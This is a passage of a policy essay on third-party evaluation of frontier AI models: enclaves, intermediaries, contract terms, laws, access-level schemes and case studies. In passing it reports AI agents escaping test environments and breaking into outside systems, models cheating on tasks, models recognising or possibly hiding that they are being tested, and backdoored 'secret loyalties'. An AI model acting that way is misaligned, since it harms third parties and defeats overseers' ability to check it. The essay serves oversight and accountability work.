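In the virology test, data goes in once and comes out once, but an agent that repairs a program needs somewhere to run that program and the other software it depends on. If each of the 180 such tasks in the earlier example came with its own set of programs, both sides would have to approve far more code than in either pilot, where people's time was already the main burden.

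Internet access is even harder to provide, because an enclave protects secrets mainly by restricting what leaves it. An agent searching the web for help with a secret task would probably reveal part of the task in its search terms. If the agent could send files anywhere, the developer would also worry that the model's weights could leak. For some tests, the evaluator could load copies of the necessary software and web pages into the enclave beforehand. The evaluator could also keep the tools on its own machines and connect them to the model in the enclave over an encrypted connection. The developer would then see only the amount and timing of the traffic, but it would have to trust the evaluator to keep the agent under control.

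A developer might reasonably refuse a sealed test after the incidents of summer 2026, in which OpenAI's models reached real systems during outside tests. If a model were breaking into somebody's website during a sealed test, the developer's staff could not read its commands. The evaluator would need to monitor the agent closely and be able to stop it immediately.

Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model running in an enclave tampered with its weights or its restrictions, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. This would require the enclave to keep measuring its software during the test, because a measurement taken only at the start doesn't reflect later changes to the running program.

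### Where each alternative places trust

The alternatives to an enclave differ in what they hide and whom the parties have to trust.

| Arrangement | Developer can read the questions | Evaluator can read the weights | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | No | No | The chip's manufacturer and a careful check of the software |
| Intermediary that runs its own copy of the model | No | No | The intermediary's honesty and security |
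| Intermediary that uses the developer's API | Yes | No | The developer's promises about its logs |
| Existing zero-knowledge audits | Yes | No | The mathematics and the code that implements it |
| Copy of the weights for the evaluator | No | Yes | The evaluator's honesty and security |

An intermediary that tests the model through the developer's API can hide which evaluator wrote a question, but the developer still receives the question. To keep the virology questions secret, the intermediary needs to run the model on its own machines or in an enclave.

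The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began to act as an intermediary in the summer of 2026. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes a sealed-off testbed for models that developers submit voluntarily. The evaluation period began in August. Other organisations can supply the test data, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the results. The first three tasks measure how well models analyse images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. According to the *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, NIST protects both models and data as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but unclassified material. This level of protection may satisfy the maker of a specialised image model, but a frontier developer would probably want stronger protection for its most valuable weights.

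Unlike an enclave, an intermediary can use judgement. If the answer key to a virology test had errors, a virologist working for the intermediary could notice them and tell both sides how many questions were faulty. The intermediary could also search the developer's training data for the evaluator's questions and report only the number of matches.

Outside researchers have already analyzed a company's data without seeing it and without using an intermediary. Beers and Toner describe a study in which researchers used OpenMined's software to examine Dailymotion, a French video platform. The researchers wrote their code on mock data, and the company approved it and ran it on real records. They found that Dailymotion's recommendations did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. But Dailymotion knew exactly what they were asking, and keeping that secret too would require an intermediary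 or an enclave.

An intermediary holds the secrets of both sides, so a thief or a dishonest employee could take everything at once. It may also be less neutral than it looks. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Amazon and Anthropic among the organisations whose staff have worked in the group behind AILuminate. These staff bring useful expertise, but their employers also build models that the benchmark could test. In the Google pilot, MLCommons limited this risk by requiring the question writers to keep the questions confidential and by not sharing them widely within its working groups. An evaluator choosing an intermediary should ask who funds and governs it and which of its members will see the questions.

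A developer might be more willing to accept an intermediary that used an enclave and inspected only the code. The intermediary could vouch for the parts each side wanted to hide from the other without holding the weights or the questions in readable form.

### Zero-knowledge audits

The zero-knowledge proofs described earlier can also cover a whole audit. The developer commits to its weights, runs the agreed test and proves that those weights produced the reported result, so nobody has to trust a chip's manufacturer.

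In existing audit schemes, the developer runs the calculation on its own computers, so it must have the questions. Bucknall and colleagues suggested that cryptographers might one day prove that the operator of an API had not logged an evaluator's queries, but they knew of no work that achieved this. It looks difficult, because proving that a server did one calculation correctly doesn't show that nobody copied the inputs beforehand.

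The schemes can still protect a single test if the developer commits to the model's weights before it receives the questions. A developer that commits on Monday and receives the virology questions on Tuesday can't have trained the committed model on them, and the proof prevents it from switching to another model afterwards. But the developer can keep the questions and train its next model on them, so the method suits questions that the evaluator intends to publish or retire anyway.

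Other cryptographic methods let a computer work on data while it remains encrypted, which could in principle hide both the questions and the weights without special chips. These methods are generally much slower than ordinary computing. An enclave adds little computing time because it decrypts the data inside the chip and calculates on it normally.

### Giving the evaluator a copy

If an evaluator has its own copy of the weights, the developer can't see its queries, limit them or end the test early. The evaluator can also do things that an ordinary API doesn't allow, such as studying and altering the signals inside the model, seeing the exact probability of each word and repeating a run under identical conditions.

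Such access is very rare for proprietary frontier models. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received readable frontier weights to protect a benchmark. They say that some evaluators get direct access to weights for other high-stakes testing, but that these evaluators tend to have close relationships with the developer, for example as employees. With this kind of access, the weights stay on the developer's systems, where the developer can record what the evaluators do.

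Developers have good reasons to hesitate before giving evaluators a model's weights. A thief could use stolen weights indefinitely, because the developer can't cancel them as it can an API key. At METR, an attacker used a stolen API key for three weeks before anyone noticed. An evaluator holding frontier weights would need security close to the developer's, which few small nonprofits could afford. After the test, it would also have no simple way to prove that it had deleted every copy.

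A government laboratory may be better able to guard the weights, and a government could require a developer to provide them. But the developer might fear that other parts of the government would use the model for their own purposes. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a poorly designed legal requirement for external evaluation could reverse the present imbalance, giving evaluators access while weakening the model's security. An evaluator with a copy also can't be sure the developer supplied the right version unless it can compare the file's hash with an independent record.

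As a compromise, the developer could give the evaluator an encrypted copy of the model that works only inside an enclave on the evaluator's premises. The evaluator would control the testing dates, the number of queries and the off switch, while the developer would keep the weights secret. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a similar proposal, the Weight Custody Manifest from the company OPAQUE. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips.

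## Writing the terms of access

Most evaluators will probably keep testing through an ordinary API, without an enclave or a copy of the weights, so their protection has to come from the agreement they sign with the developer. Even a sealed test needs an agreement, because hardware can't determine how long the test lasts or who decides what to publish.

If the virology evaluator is negotiating for a named account on an unreleased model, it can borrow wording from several published texts, though most of them put more duties on the evaluator than on the developer.

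### Texts to borrow from

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers evaluators the most protection. Independent experts wrote it to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and the safety chapter is relevant only to the few developers of the most advanced models. An appendix covers outside tests used in a developer's risk assessment before release, and a separate passage covers tests of models already on the market. A developer can skip the pre-release tests if its model counts as no riskier than one already assessed, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any.

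AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, mainly concerns how evaluators should behave. According to SecureBio, which helped write the standard, evaluators should get enough access, avoid conflicts of interest, keep control of their methods and analysis, explain them openly, and protect sensitive information.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) reflects the developers' priorities. It calls for evaluators to follow strict data-handling rules and confidentiality agreements, and for developers to share "only the minimum information necessary". It places no matching duty on developers to protect an evaluator's questions. OpenAI's guidance of May 2026 doesn't either, although it is detailed about what a good evaluation report should contain.

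### Who may read the queries

Developers that have signed the European Commission's Code may not undermine an outside test before a model's release by "storing and/or analysing inputs and/or outputs" unless the evaluators expressly allow it. For an evaluator with 500 secret questions, this is the most useful rule in any of the texts, because by default the developer may keep nothing.

The rule is looser once a model is on sale. Signatories may then access, store and analyse evaluators' results to assess and reduce systemic risk, which includes dangers such as biological attacks and loss of control over a model. An evaluator that repeats part of its test after release would therefore expose the same questions with less protection. It should ask for its own agreement to apply the stricter rule to both tests.

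The breadth of the permission also matters, because a developer could demand permission to store everything as a condition of access, and an evaluator with little bargaining power might accept. A complete ban on storage may not be available for models with compulsory retention, such as Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, but the evaluator can still limit who opens the queries and why. For example, the agreement could allow only named security staff to open them, only to investigate a suspected breach or use outside the agreed subjects, and require the developer to report each opening within two working days. The limit should also apply to software that reports to other staff, since the release team could learn nearly as much from an AI-written summary as from the queries.

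Complying with the Code may itself expose a few questions to the developer. Signatories must send a risk report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for many more. If this covers outside tests, as it appears to, the developer would need some of the virology questions to write its report. The agreement could require the evaluator to send the samples directly to the AI Office instead, if the office accepts that.

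### Keeping and deleting records

A deletion clause should set a date and list the data it covers. Besides the query log, the developer may hold backups, classifier scores, summaries and support tickets that quote a question. A named employee should confirm in writing that the developer has deleted all of this data. If a court orders the developer to keep or hand over the data, the evaluator should hear about it in time to object.

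Developers may also want the evaluator to delete the model's answers, particularly those from a version without safeguards, but the evaluator may need them to correct its results. OpenAI gives an example from METR's test of GPT-5.4, which measured the model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. METR first calculated a time horizon of about 13 hours. After people reviewed the model's successes and METR excluded those that came from cheating, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. METR could not have made this correction if it had already deleted the transcripts. Charnock and colleagues mention escrow, in which a third party holds the sensitive material, as an option.

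### Training and other uses

SecureBio forbids developers to train on any part of its tests, though it presents this as its own practice, not as part of AEF-1. The Code forbids signatories to train on test inputs or outputs from released models without the evaluator's permission.

Banning only training on the queries leaves gaps, because a developer could still write similar questions or use the logged ones to choose between candidate models. The clause should forbid using the queries, the answers or anything derived from them to train, select or adjust any model. It probably needs one exception, for repairing dangerous flaws. If the test reveals that a filter lets through requests for pathogen recipes, few people would want the developer to leave it unrepaired. The evaluator could permit the repair and then retire the questions involved.

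Besides comparing old questions with fresh ones, an evaluator can look for a breach by adding canary strings, which are unique runs of characters, to its test material. If a later model can complete a string when given the first half, it was almost certainly trained on text that contained the string. But a developer can easily strip the strings out, so they are better for detecting accidental training on the test material than deliberate cheating.

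SecureBio adds canary strings to its tests but doesn't rely on them or on the ban. It keeps some tasks from everyone outside the organisation, withholds the solutions to others, and reports only overall scores, so that developers can't tell which tasks to work on.

### Speed, outages and changes to the model

Under the European Commission's Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, but several of the evaluators described earlier had a week or less. Evaluators should also get enough computing power to run tests in parallel and repeat them, but the Code gives no figures. An agreement should guarantee a rate, such as 250,000 tokens a minute, instead of only setting a maximum.

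The rate should also allow for tests that the developer requests. OpenAI asks evaluators that measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its agent software. An evaluator that prefers its own scaffold might therefore have to run its tasks twice.

If the agreement extends the test window automatically after an outage, the extension should cover lost work as well as downtime, because an outage of a few minutes can ruin a run that has already taken nine hours. If the release date can't move, the evaluator could keep access to the tested version after launch and state in its first report that the work was incomplete.

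An evaluator can prove a breach of these terms more easily than a breach of any others, because its own computers record every error and slow response. Signatories of the Code must also describe to the AI Office what access they gave outside evaluators, or arrange for the evaluators to send that description directly. Evaluators should prefer to send it themselves so that they can list the hours they lost.

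The developer should give notice before any change that could alter the answers, not only before introducing new weights, and should keep the old version running until the test ends. If it has to repair a dangerous fault at once, it can give notice the same day. The Code helps little here. For a model offered as an online service, its documentation form lists a web address as an example of the evidence of authenticity that developers should provide, but that address can stay the same when the developer replaces the model behind it.

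### Cutting off access

A developer has to be able to stop a test immediately if an agent breaks into a real system, as happened in the summer of 2026. But a vague ground such as "security concerns" would let the developer stop almost any test, so the agreement should list the acceptable grounds, such as a stolen key, a breach of confidentiality, harm to outside systems or testing beyond the agreed subjects. The agreement could also treat every stop as a pause. Unless the developer gives a written reason within two working days, access would resume and the test window would be extended by the time lost. Either way, the evaluator should keep the results it already has.

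*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on officially approved evaluators, proposes a neutral arbitrator for disputes over access to information. The arbitrator's decision would be final and legally binding, and a company that objected to a request would have to suggest an alternative. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly lets online platforms that object to a researcher's request offer other data. Ordinary arbitration could easily outlast a 14-day test, so the two sides would need to choose the arbitrator before the test and set a deadline of perhaps 48 hours for a decision.

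The paper also recommends that evaluators be free to conclude that they had too little evidence to judge. Otherwise, a developer could cut off a test before evaluators found anything and present the lack of findings as a pass.

### What the developer may remove from the report

Recent agreements and proposals give developers very different powers over what evaluators publish.

| Terms | What the developer can remove or stop |
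|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | Any publication that lacks its written approval |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, 2026 | Any non-public information, except an agreed description of the scope and terms |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Any non-public information about itself, but not the report |
| Dario Amodei's proposal for Anthropic, 2026 | Security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party confidential information, but nothing merely because it is unfavourable |
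| SecureBio's practice under AEF-1 | Confidential business information, but not to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings |

A ban on developers removing findings for being unfavourable is sensible but hard to enforce, because a finding can be both unfavourable and commercially sensitive. Suppose a filter misses 30 of the 100 most dangerous virology questions. The developer could argue, perhaps sincerely, that the figure would help attackers and competitors. Anthropic's redactions of November 2026 showed how much evidence a developer can remove on commercial grounds. The clause should require the developer to give a reason for each cut, let the evaluator mark where the cuts are, and send disputes to a neutral person. The evaluator should also state, as SecureBio does, whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

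The excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 are the least favourable to evaluators. They required testers' work to be "submitted to OpenAI for review and approval in writing prior to any publication". OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and listed reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after such a review. But the wording would also have let OpenAI refuse approval for other reasons. The agreements it signed a year later with Apollo Research and others are more generous.

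Under the excerpted terms, a model's outputs remain confidential unless OpenAI has released that version to the public by the proposed publication date. OpenAI may never release a version without safeguards, so an evaluator might need special permission to quote that version's answers even after the launch. The terms of the agreement are also confidential, which could prevent an evaluator from telling readers what restrictions it worked under. METR and Redwood Research avoided this problem at OpenAI with a description of the scope and terms that the company could not redact.

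### When the evaluator may publish

A right to publish is of little use if the developer can delay publication indefinitely. After a model's release, signatories of the European Commission's Code can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days from the day they learn of the findings. They can do so for longer only if it is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

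Thirty business days, or six weeks, may be reasonable when a developer has to repair a flaw in a model that millions of people use. But if a test finishes a week before launch, that delay would let the developer release the model five weeks before the public learned the results. The Code sets no such deadline for pre-release tests, but when signatories pass evaluators' reports to the AI Office, the evaluators keep control over publication. An agreement for pre-release tests could allow ten business days for comments, or until launch if that comes sooner.

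### How METR and four companies agreed to publish

METR's Frontier Risk Report covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, and METR has been unusually open about the terms of its access. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

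The companies had no right to approve the public report itself. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on some earlier agreements. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor changes in response to their comments.

However, until a company had approved the disclosure of its information, it could leave without public notice. If six companies had joined and two had left after reading damaging private reports, the public would have seen the same four names. There is no sign that this happened, but readers can't rule it out, so the report is weak evidence about the whole industry. The exit clause that Charnock and colleagues discuss would be better, because the public would at least learn that the assessment had taken place.

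METR flagged redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It removed some interesting supporting details without marking each one.

METR also explains how its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and challenged redactions only when they seemed fairly important. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but adds that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

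Careful authors leave out weak claims, but an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill may, without noticing, demand stronger evidence for criticism than for praise. Few evaluators admit that such concerns influence them. Readers also lost the comparisons between companies, which a customer or regulator might have found especially useful. An evaluator could reduce the problem by letting a colleague who never deals with the developers decide which claims to leave out.

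### Protection from retaliation

For tests of released models, signatories of the European Commission's Code promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against the evaluators they have admitted. In return, evaluators must not intentionally do any of the following:

- disrupt the service without permission
- misuse confidential user data
- create a significant risk to public safety
- use their findings to threaten anyone.

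Evaluators must also follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing flaws. The Code's appendix on pre-release testing has no equivalent promise, so evaluators should copy this wording into their own agreements.

Besides lawsuits and blocked accounts, an evaluator whose report displeases a developer risks being replaced next time or losing free tokens. Neither is clearly "legal or technical" retaliation, and METR's account suggests that evaluators worry about such losses even when nobody has threatened them. A commitment to several tests, such as those of the next three major releases, would help because the developer could not drop the evaluator after the first bad result. Charnock and colleagues also recommend preserving evaluators' whistleblowing rights, so that a confidentiality clause can't stop them from reporting serious danger to the authorities.

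### Breaches that the evaluator can't detect

| Clause | How a breach might show | Could the evaluator detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading queries | The developer's staff know something that only the queries contained | Rarely |
| Retention and deletion | Old queries turn up in a leak, a lawsuit or an audit | Almost never |
| Training on test data | The model does better on old questions than on fresh ones, or completes a canary string | Sometimes, but not if the developer imitated the questions |
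| Speed and outages | The evaluator's own records show errors and delays | Yes |
| Notice of model changes | Answers to daily check questions shift | Large changes usually, small or partial ones rarely |
| Cutting off access | The account stops working and the developer gives no agreed reason | Yes, but not the true motive |
| Redaction | The developer demands a cut outside the agreed categories | Yes, but not whether its stated reason is sincere |
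| Publication | The developer blocks the report after the deadline | Yes |
| Retaliation | A ban, a lawsuit, fewer free tokens or no further invitations | Bans and lawsuits yes, but rarely the reason for lost work |

The virology evaluator cares most about who reads its questions and how long the developer keeps them, but can check almost nothing about either. It could ask for an independent auditor to inspect the developer's access records after the test. The auditor would report only who, if anyone, had opened the queries and whether the developer had deleted the data on time. But an auditor who relies on records the developer controls could miss a copy made outside the normal system.

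A financial penalty would give the developer another reason to keep its promise, but only if someone could detect a breach. An evaluator that gets neither an audit nor a sealed test should assume that the developer may retain anything it sends, and so should not send its reserve questions.

### What the law requires

Contracts would matter less if the law set minimum terms, but so far it rarely does. The Code's limits on storing test data bind only developers that have signed it. The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate the most advanced models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, but that doesn't help an evaluator working under a private agreement.

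Illinois has gone furthest in the US, with SB 315 requiring yearly audits. According to *Key Institutional Considerations*, the audits start in 2028, and the auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies. These audits check compliance with the law, which is different from testing a model with secret questions.

The Illinois audit could still help evaluators indirectly. According to Charnock and colleagues, SB 315 also requires developers to publish a framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. An evaluator could ask a developer to include its promises about query logs in that framework. The auditor might then check those promises every year, with access that the evaluator doesn't have.

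Other states have mostly set rules for evaluators without giving them rights against developers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes these laws:

- California's SB 813 lets evaluators apply for an official designation if they can show expertise, independence and documented methods. It doesn't require any developer to use them. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.
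- Connecticut will select up to five evaluators for a pilot. Companies that pass their checks can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, which gives them a reason to take part.
- Virginia has ordered a study of whether such evaluators would be useful.

Two federal proposals would make a bigger difference. As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct, but also override some state AI laws.

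A legal right to audit doesn't guarantee access to the evidence. The paper describes how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside company for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor asked for that data, the agency failed to provide all of it on time, which held up later audits. A law or contract should therefore also bind any supplier or cloud company that holds the records.

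### Safe harbours for ordinary accounts

Someone who tests a released model from an ordinary account must accept the developer's standard terms without negotiation, and those terms may forbid the tests they want to run. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models this way risk losing access or facing legal threats.

Charnock and colleagues summarise two protections that Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 for people who test AI in good faith. A legal safe harbour would protect testers from legal reprisals, and a technical safe harbour would stop the developer from suspending their accounts. A researcher needs both, because a promise not to sue is of little use if an automatic filter closes the account for asking repeated virology questions. Computer security provides a precedent. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, recommends that organisations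 treat good-faith research under their disclosure policies as authorised.

A developer cannot easily tell a researcher from a criminal who sends the same questions. Researchers could register with a university or another trusted body rather than with the developer, so that the developer would not recognise their accounts and tests could remain unannounced. If the developer blocked an account, that body could confirm that it belonged to a registered researcher and ask the developer to restore it. The developer would learn who was testing only after it had blocked them. A dishonest researcher could abuse this arrangement, so the protection should lapse for anyone who uses the answers to cause harm.

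The EU Code's promise against retaliation is narrower. It covers evaluators the developer has admitted under its own published criteria, so a researcher who simply opens an account may get no protection.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) describes a later proposal by 34 authors to protect researchers, standardise flaw reports and coordinate the response to them. If one prompt got past the filters of three companies' models, a coordinator could pass a single report to all three. This works well for a flaw that the researcher wants developers to fix, but less well for a set of questions the researcher hopes to reuse, because the report would have to show developers what was asked. A safe harbour wouldn't keep those questions secret either, since the developer could still store them under its standard terms.

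## Choosing an access mode and judging a finished evaluation

The terms an evaluator should negotiate depend on its access mode. An ordinary API sends the evaluator's questions to the developer's servers whatever the contract says, and an evaluator can't use an enclave to learn how a company handles its security alerts. The table compares the six modes, assuming that an intermediary runs its own copy of the model.

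| Access mode | Hides the questions from the developer? | Hides the method? | Hides the fact and date of the test? | Who can stop the test? | Can the evaluator check the model's identity? | Depth | Developer's main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public account | No | Partly | Yes, if untraceable | Developer | Largely | Answers, with safeguards on | Little more than from any customer |
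| Named evaluator account | No | Partly | No | Developer | Weakly | Answers, sometimes also the model's reasoning or a version without safeguards | Theft or misuse of the account |
| On-site work | Rarely | Rarely | No | Developer | Yes, from company records | Checkpoints, training data, documents and staff | Leaks of trade secrets |
| Secure enclave | Yes | Partly | No | Whoever runs the machine | Yes, if the public service has attestation too | Usually answers or a score | Misuse that it can't see, or a flaw that leaks the weights |
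| Neutral intermediary | Yes | Yes | Partly | Intermediary | Yes, through the intermediary | Whatever both sides allow | Theft of the weights from the intermediary |
| Copy of the weights | Yes | Yes | Partly | Evaluator | Only against an independent record | Everything inside the model, nothing about the company | Permanent loss of control over the weights |

Some of these ratings are debatable. With an ordinary account, the query log reveals part of the method but not the scoring code. An enclave gets the same rating because the developer has to approve the evaluator's code, even if the evaluator has redacted parts of it. On-site evaluators can hide a little of their work by searching an offline copy of the company's data.

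A test run through a public account stays hidden only until a filter flags the questions for a reviewer. A developer that has handed over its weights knows that tests will follow, but not when. It also can't stop a test under way, though it could go to court to get the weights back. With an enclave, a developer that doesn't run the machine can still prevent the test by refusing to approve the code.

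An evaluator with a public account is testing the product itself, which mostly settles whether the tested model is the one customers use, although a developer could serve different versions to different customers. On-site evaluators can check deployment records, but because the developer keeps them, the records are better evidence against a mix-up than against deliberate deception. An enclave could return a model's internal signals as well as its answers, but each extra output might reveal the developer's secrets.

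An evaluator that needs to keep its questions secret and also learn about the company in depth will usually have to combine access modes. The modes that best hide the questions reveal almost nothing about the company, and on-site work, which reveals the most, does very little to hide them from the developer.

### What three published schemes rank

Two of the schemes for describing access appeared in January 2026, and their names are easy to confuse. Charnock and colleagues' access levels, AL1 to AL3, rank access by how much of a model evaluators can reach, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

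AL1 gives evaluators more access than many of them get. It lets them query checkpoints and a version without safety training, read the model's reasoning, switch filters off, and work for at least 20 business days. Apollo Research's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted less than a week, which was too short to meet AL1. AL2 adds fine-tuning and the probability of each token. AL3 adds full access to the signals inside the model and detailed information about its training data. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the results. They think frontier companies could provide AL2 now.

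The assurance levels AAL-1 to AAL-4, from Brundage and colleagues, rank how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Time and access | Problems it should catch | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, with API access to several versions | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in documentation | Abilities that need skilled prompting, any intentional concealment |
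| AAL-2 | Months, with some access to model internals, documents and staff | Negligence, selective reporting of results | Undisclosed training runs, long-running concealment |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to models and relevant staff | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating |

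Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The third scheme is a matrix by Hurel and colleagues, published in May 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. Its eight rows are kinds of access, such as sending queries or changing the model's internals, and its eight columns are security risks, such as theft of the model. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, and a "low" rating means the access contributes only indirectly. Overall, changing a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access in the matrix, and sending queries is one of the least dangerous.

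None of these schemes scores the evaluator's privacy, which Bucknall and colleagues treat as a separate requirement. Charnock and colleagues' three scales all measure what the developer gives the evaluator. The RUSI matrix rates accidental exposure of evaluation data as a high risk, but this refers to data that developers share with evaluators. A developer that relied on the matrix alone would tend to prefer an ordinary API with thorough logging, which lets the developer see every question the evaluator asks.

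Brundage and colleagues come closest, writing that test environments should stop the company from "observing or influencing tests", as regulators' own test facilities do for food, medical devices and car emissions. They also want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without consent. But they don't make any of this a condition of a particular level, so an audit could reach AAL-1 even if the developer had read every question.

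The omission leads to odd comparisons. Google's double-blind tests gave evaluators only the model's answers, so they would rank low on depth, although they protected the questions better than any API test. METR and Redwood Research's six days at OpenAI fit none of the access levels, because the evaluators saw a lot of internal information but couldn't question the model. A report could fix this by adding a note to its access level, such as "AL1; the developer's security reviewers could read the questions and knew the dates".

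### A secret set of biology questions

The virology evaluator mainly needs to keep 500 questions secret and to get answers from a version of the model without safeguards. It doesn't need to interview anyone or read training records. The best choice is an enclave on a cloud that the developer doesn't own, with the evaluator marking the answers on its own machine.

The main benefit of an enclave is that the evaluator can reuse its questions. Suppose it has 500 questions and wants to follow one company's models over five releases. On a named account, it could safely send only 100 fresh questions for each release. With a true score of around 40%, each result would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the difference between two releases would have one of about 7. In an enclave, it could ask all 500 questions every time. The standard errors would then be about 2 points for each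 result and at most 3 for the difference, because both models would answer the same questions.

The developer would still know the date of the test and could supply an unusually cautious model, so the evaluator should repeat part of the test from a public account after the release. It can get a baseline for that comparison by testing the version with safeguards in the same enclave.

If the developer hasn't yet adapted its largest models to run in an enclave, the evaluator will probably have to settle for a named account with zero data retention, send 100 questions and keep 400 in reserve. A government laboratory with its own copy of the model would be better, if the developer agreed to it.

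### A hidden loyalty to the company's leaders

Someone looking for a secret loyalty needs to hide the search from the people most able to obstruct it, and also needs deep access to the model. Charnock and colleagues write that backdoors are very hard to find by questioning a model, even for evaluators with the full training data. Access to the model's internals makes them easier to detect, but as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not piloted full internal access on a closed model.

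No single mode provides both, so the evaluator should combine three, in an order that gives the least warning:

1. It tests the released model from untraceable public accounts, asking the same questions about 100 people, before it requests anything from the company.
2. It goes on site with standing access to checkpoints, training data and documents, and compares the checkpoints with hashes that the company lodged earlier with an outside body.
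3. It studies the most suspicious checkpoints in an enclave outside the company's control, so that the company's logs don't show which names it tries.

Evaluators can't use the public accounts to reach a model that the company uses only internally, and a leader might well prefer to keep a disloyal model internal. Evaluators therefore need the on-site work, but the leaders will then know that an investigation has begun.

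The assurance levels show how little a clean result would mean. At AAL-3, auditors might confirm that there were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. But Lamerton and Roger needed only about 60,000 conversations to plant a loyalty. At 1,000 tokens each, that is 60 million tokens, while frontier models are trained on trillions, so the run would probably fall below the threshold. Only AAL-4 is meant to catch small hidden runs, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at that level. An evaluator that finds nothing should therefore list the models, names and circumstances it tested and avoid saying that the company's models are free of hidden loyalties.

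### A company's supervision of its own AI agents

Evaluators have to work on site to find out whether staff respond properly when an internal agent misbehaves. Outsiders learn of failures mainly when companies choose to report them. Holz notes in *Who checks what AI can do?* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently disclosed that research models broke out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Nobody outside the companies could have discovered or verified this.

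An enclave would help little, because the evaluators are studying people, software and procedures, which they can't put inside one. They also have few questions worth keeping secret for years. They mainly need to hide the timing of their planted actions from the staff who review alerts.

They should also ask for an account on the same internal model, which METR and Redwood Research lacked at OpenAI.

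The biggest danger is that the company shows evaluators its best-supervised system. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". Developers run many internal models and tools, some with wider permissions than the public product. If a company has 40 internal agent systems and fails to monitor four of them, evaluators who check five at random have a 57% chance of seeing none of the four. If the company picks the five, the chance may be close to 100%. The evaluators should get a full list of systems, compare it with records of computing use and choose the sample themselves.

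The company will still see almost everything the evaluators examine. A repaired monitor is a good result, so for this purpose that is often acceptable, provided the evaluators publish what they found before the repair.

### Ten questions for readers

Someone reading a finished evaluation can use the comparison in reverse, to work out what the developer could have seen or influenced.

1. **Which version did the evaluators test, and who uses it?** A result for a company's flagship model may not hold for its other models, or for the same model with a new tool or a looser filter.
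2. **How did they reach the model?** "External testing" can mean anything from a public account to months on site.
3. **Who at the developer could read the questions, and who knew the dates?** If the answer is missing, assume that the developer could read the questions and knew the dates.
4. **How long did the evaluators have, and how much of their plan did they finish?** For example, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face incident, begins by naming three investigators, giving their six days on site and explaining that they concentrated on one week in July.
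5. **Could the developer narrow or stop the work without readers finding out?** Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.
6. **What did the evaluators check for themselves?** A conclusion that rests on the developer's written answers deserves less confidence than one that rests on tests or original records.
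7. **Did the model seem to recognise the test?** Apollo Research (2026) describes reading a model's reasoning as a primary way to find out. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all speculated in their reasoning that they were in a test. More capable models may learn to hide it, so silence is weak evidence.
8. **Who paid, and what else does the evaluator get from the developer?** *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Developers had done 68% of them internally, and some of the outside evaluators had funding from developers they helped to evaluate.
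9. **What did the developer remove, and could it change the conclusion?** The evaluator should answer this directly.
10. **What has changed since?** The developer may have replaced the model, repaired the fault or ignored the finding.

### The questions applied to METR's Frontier Risk Report

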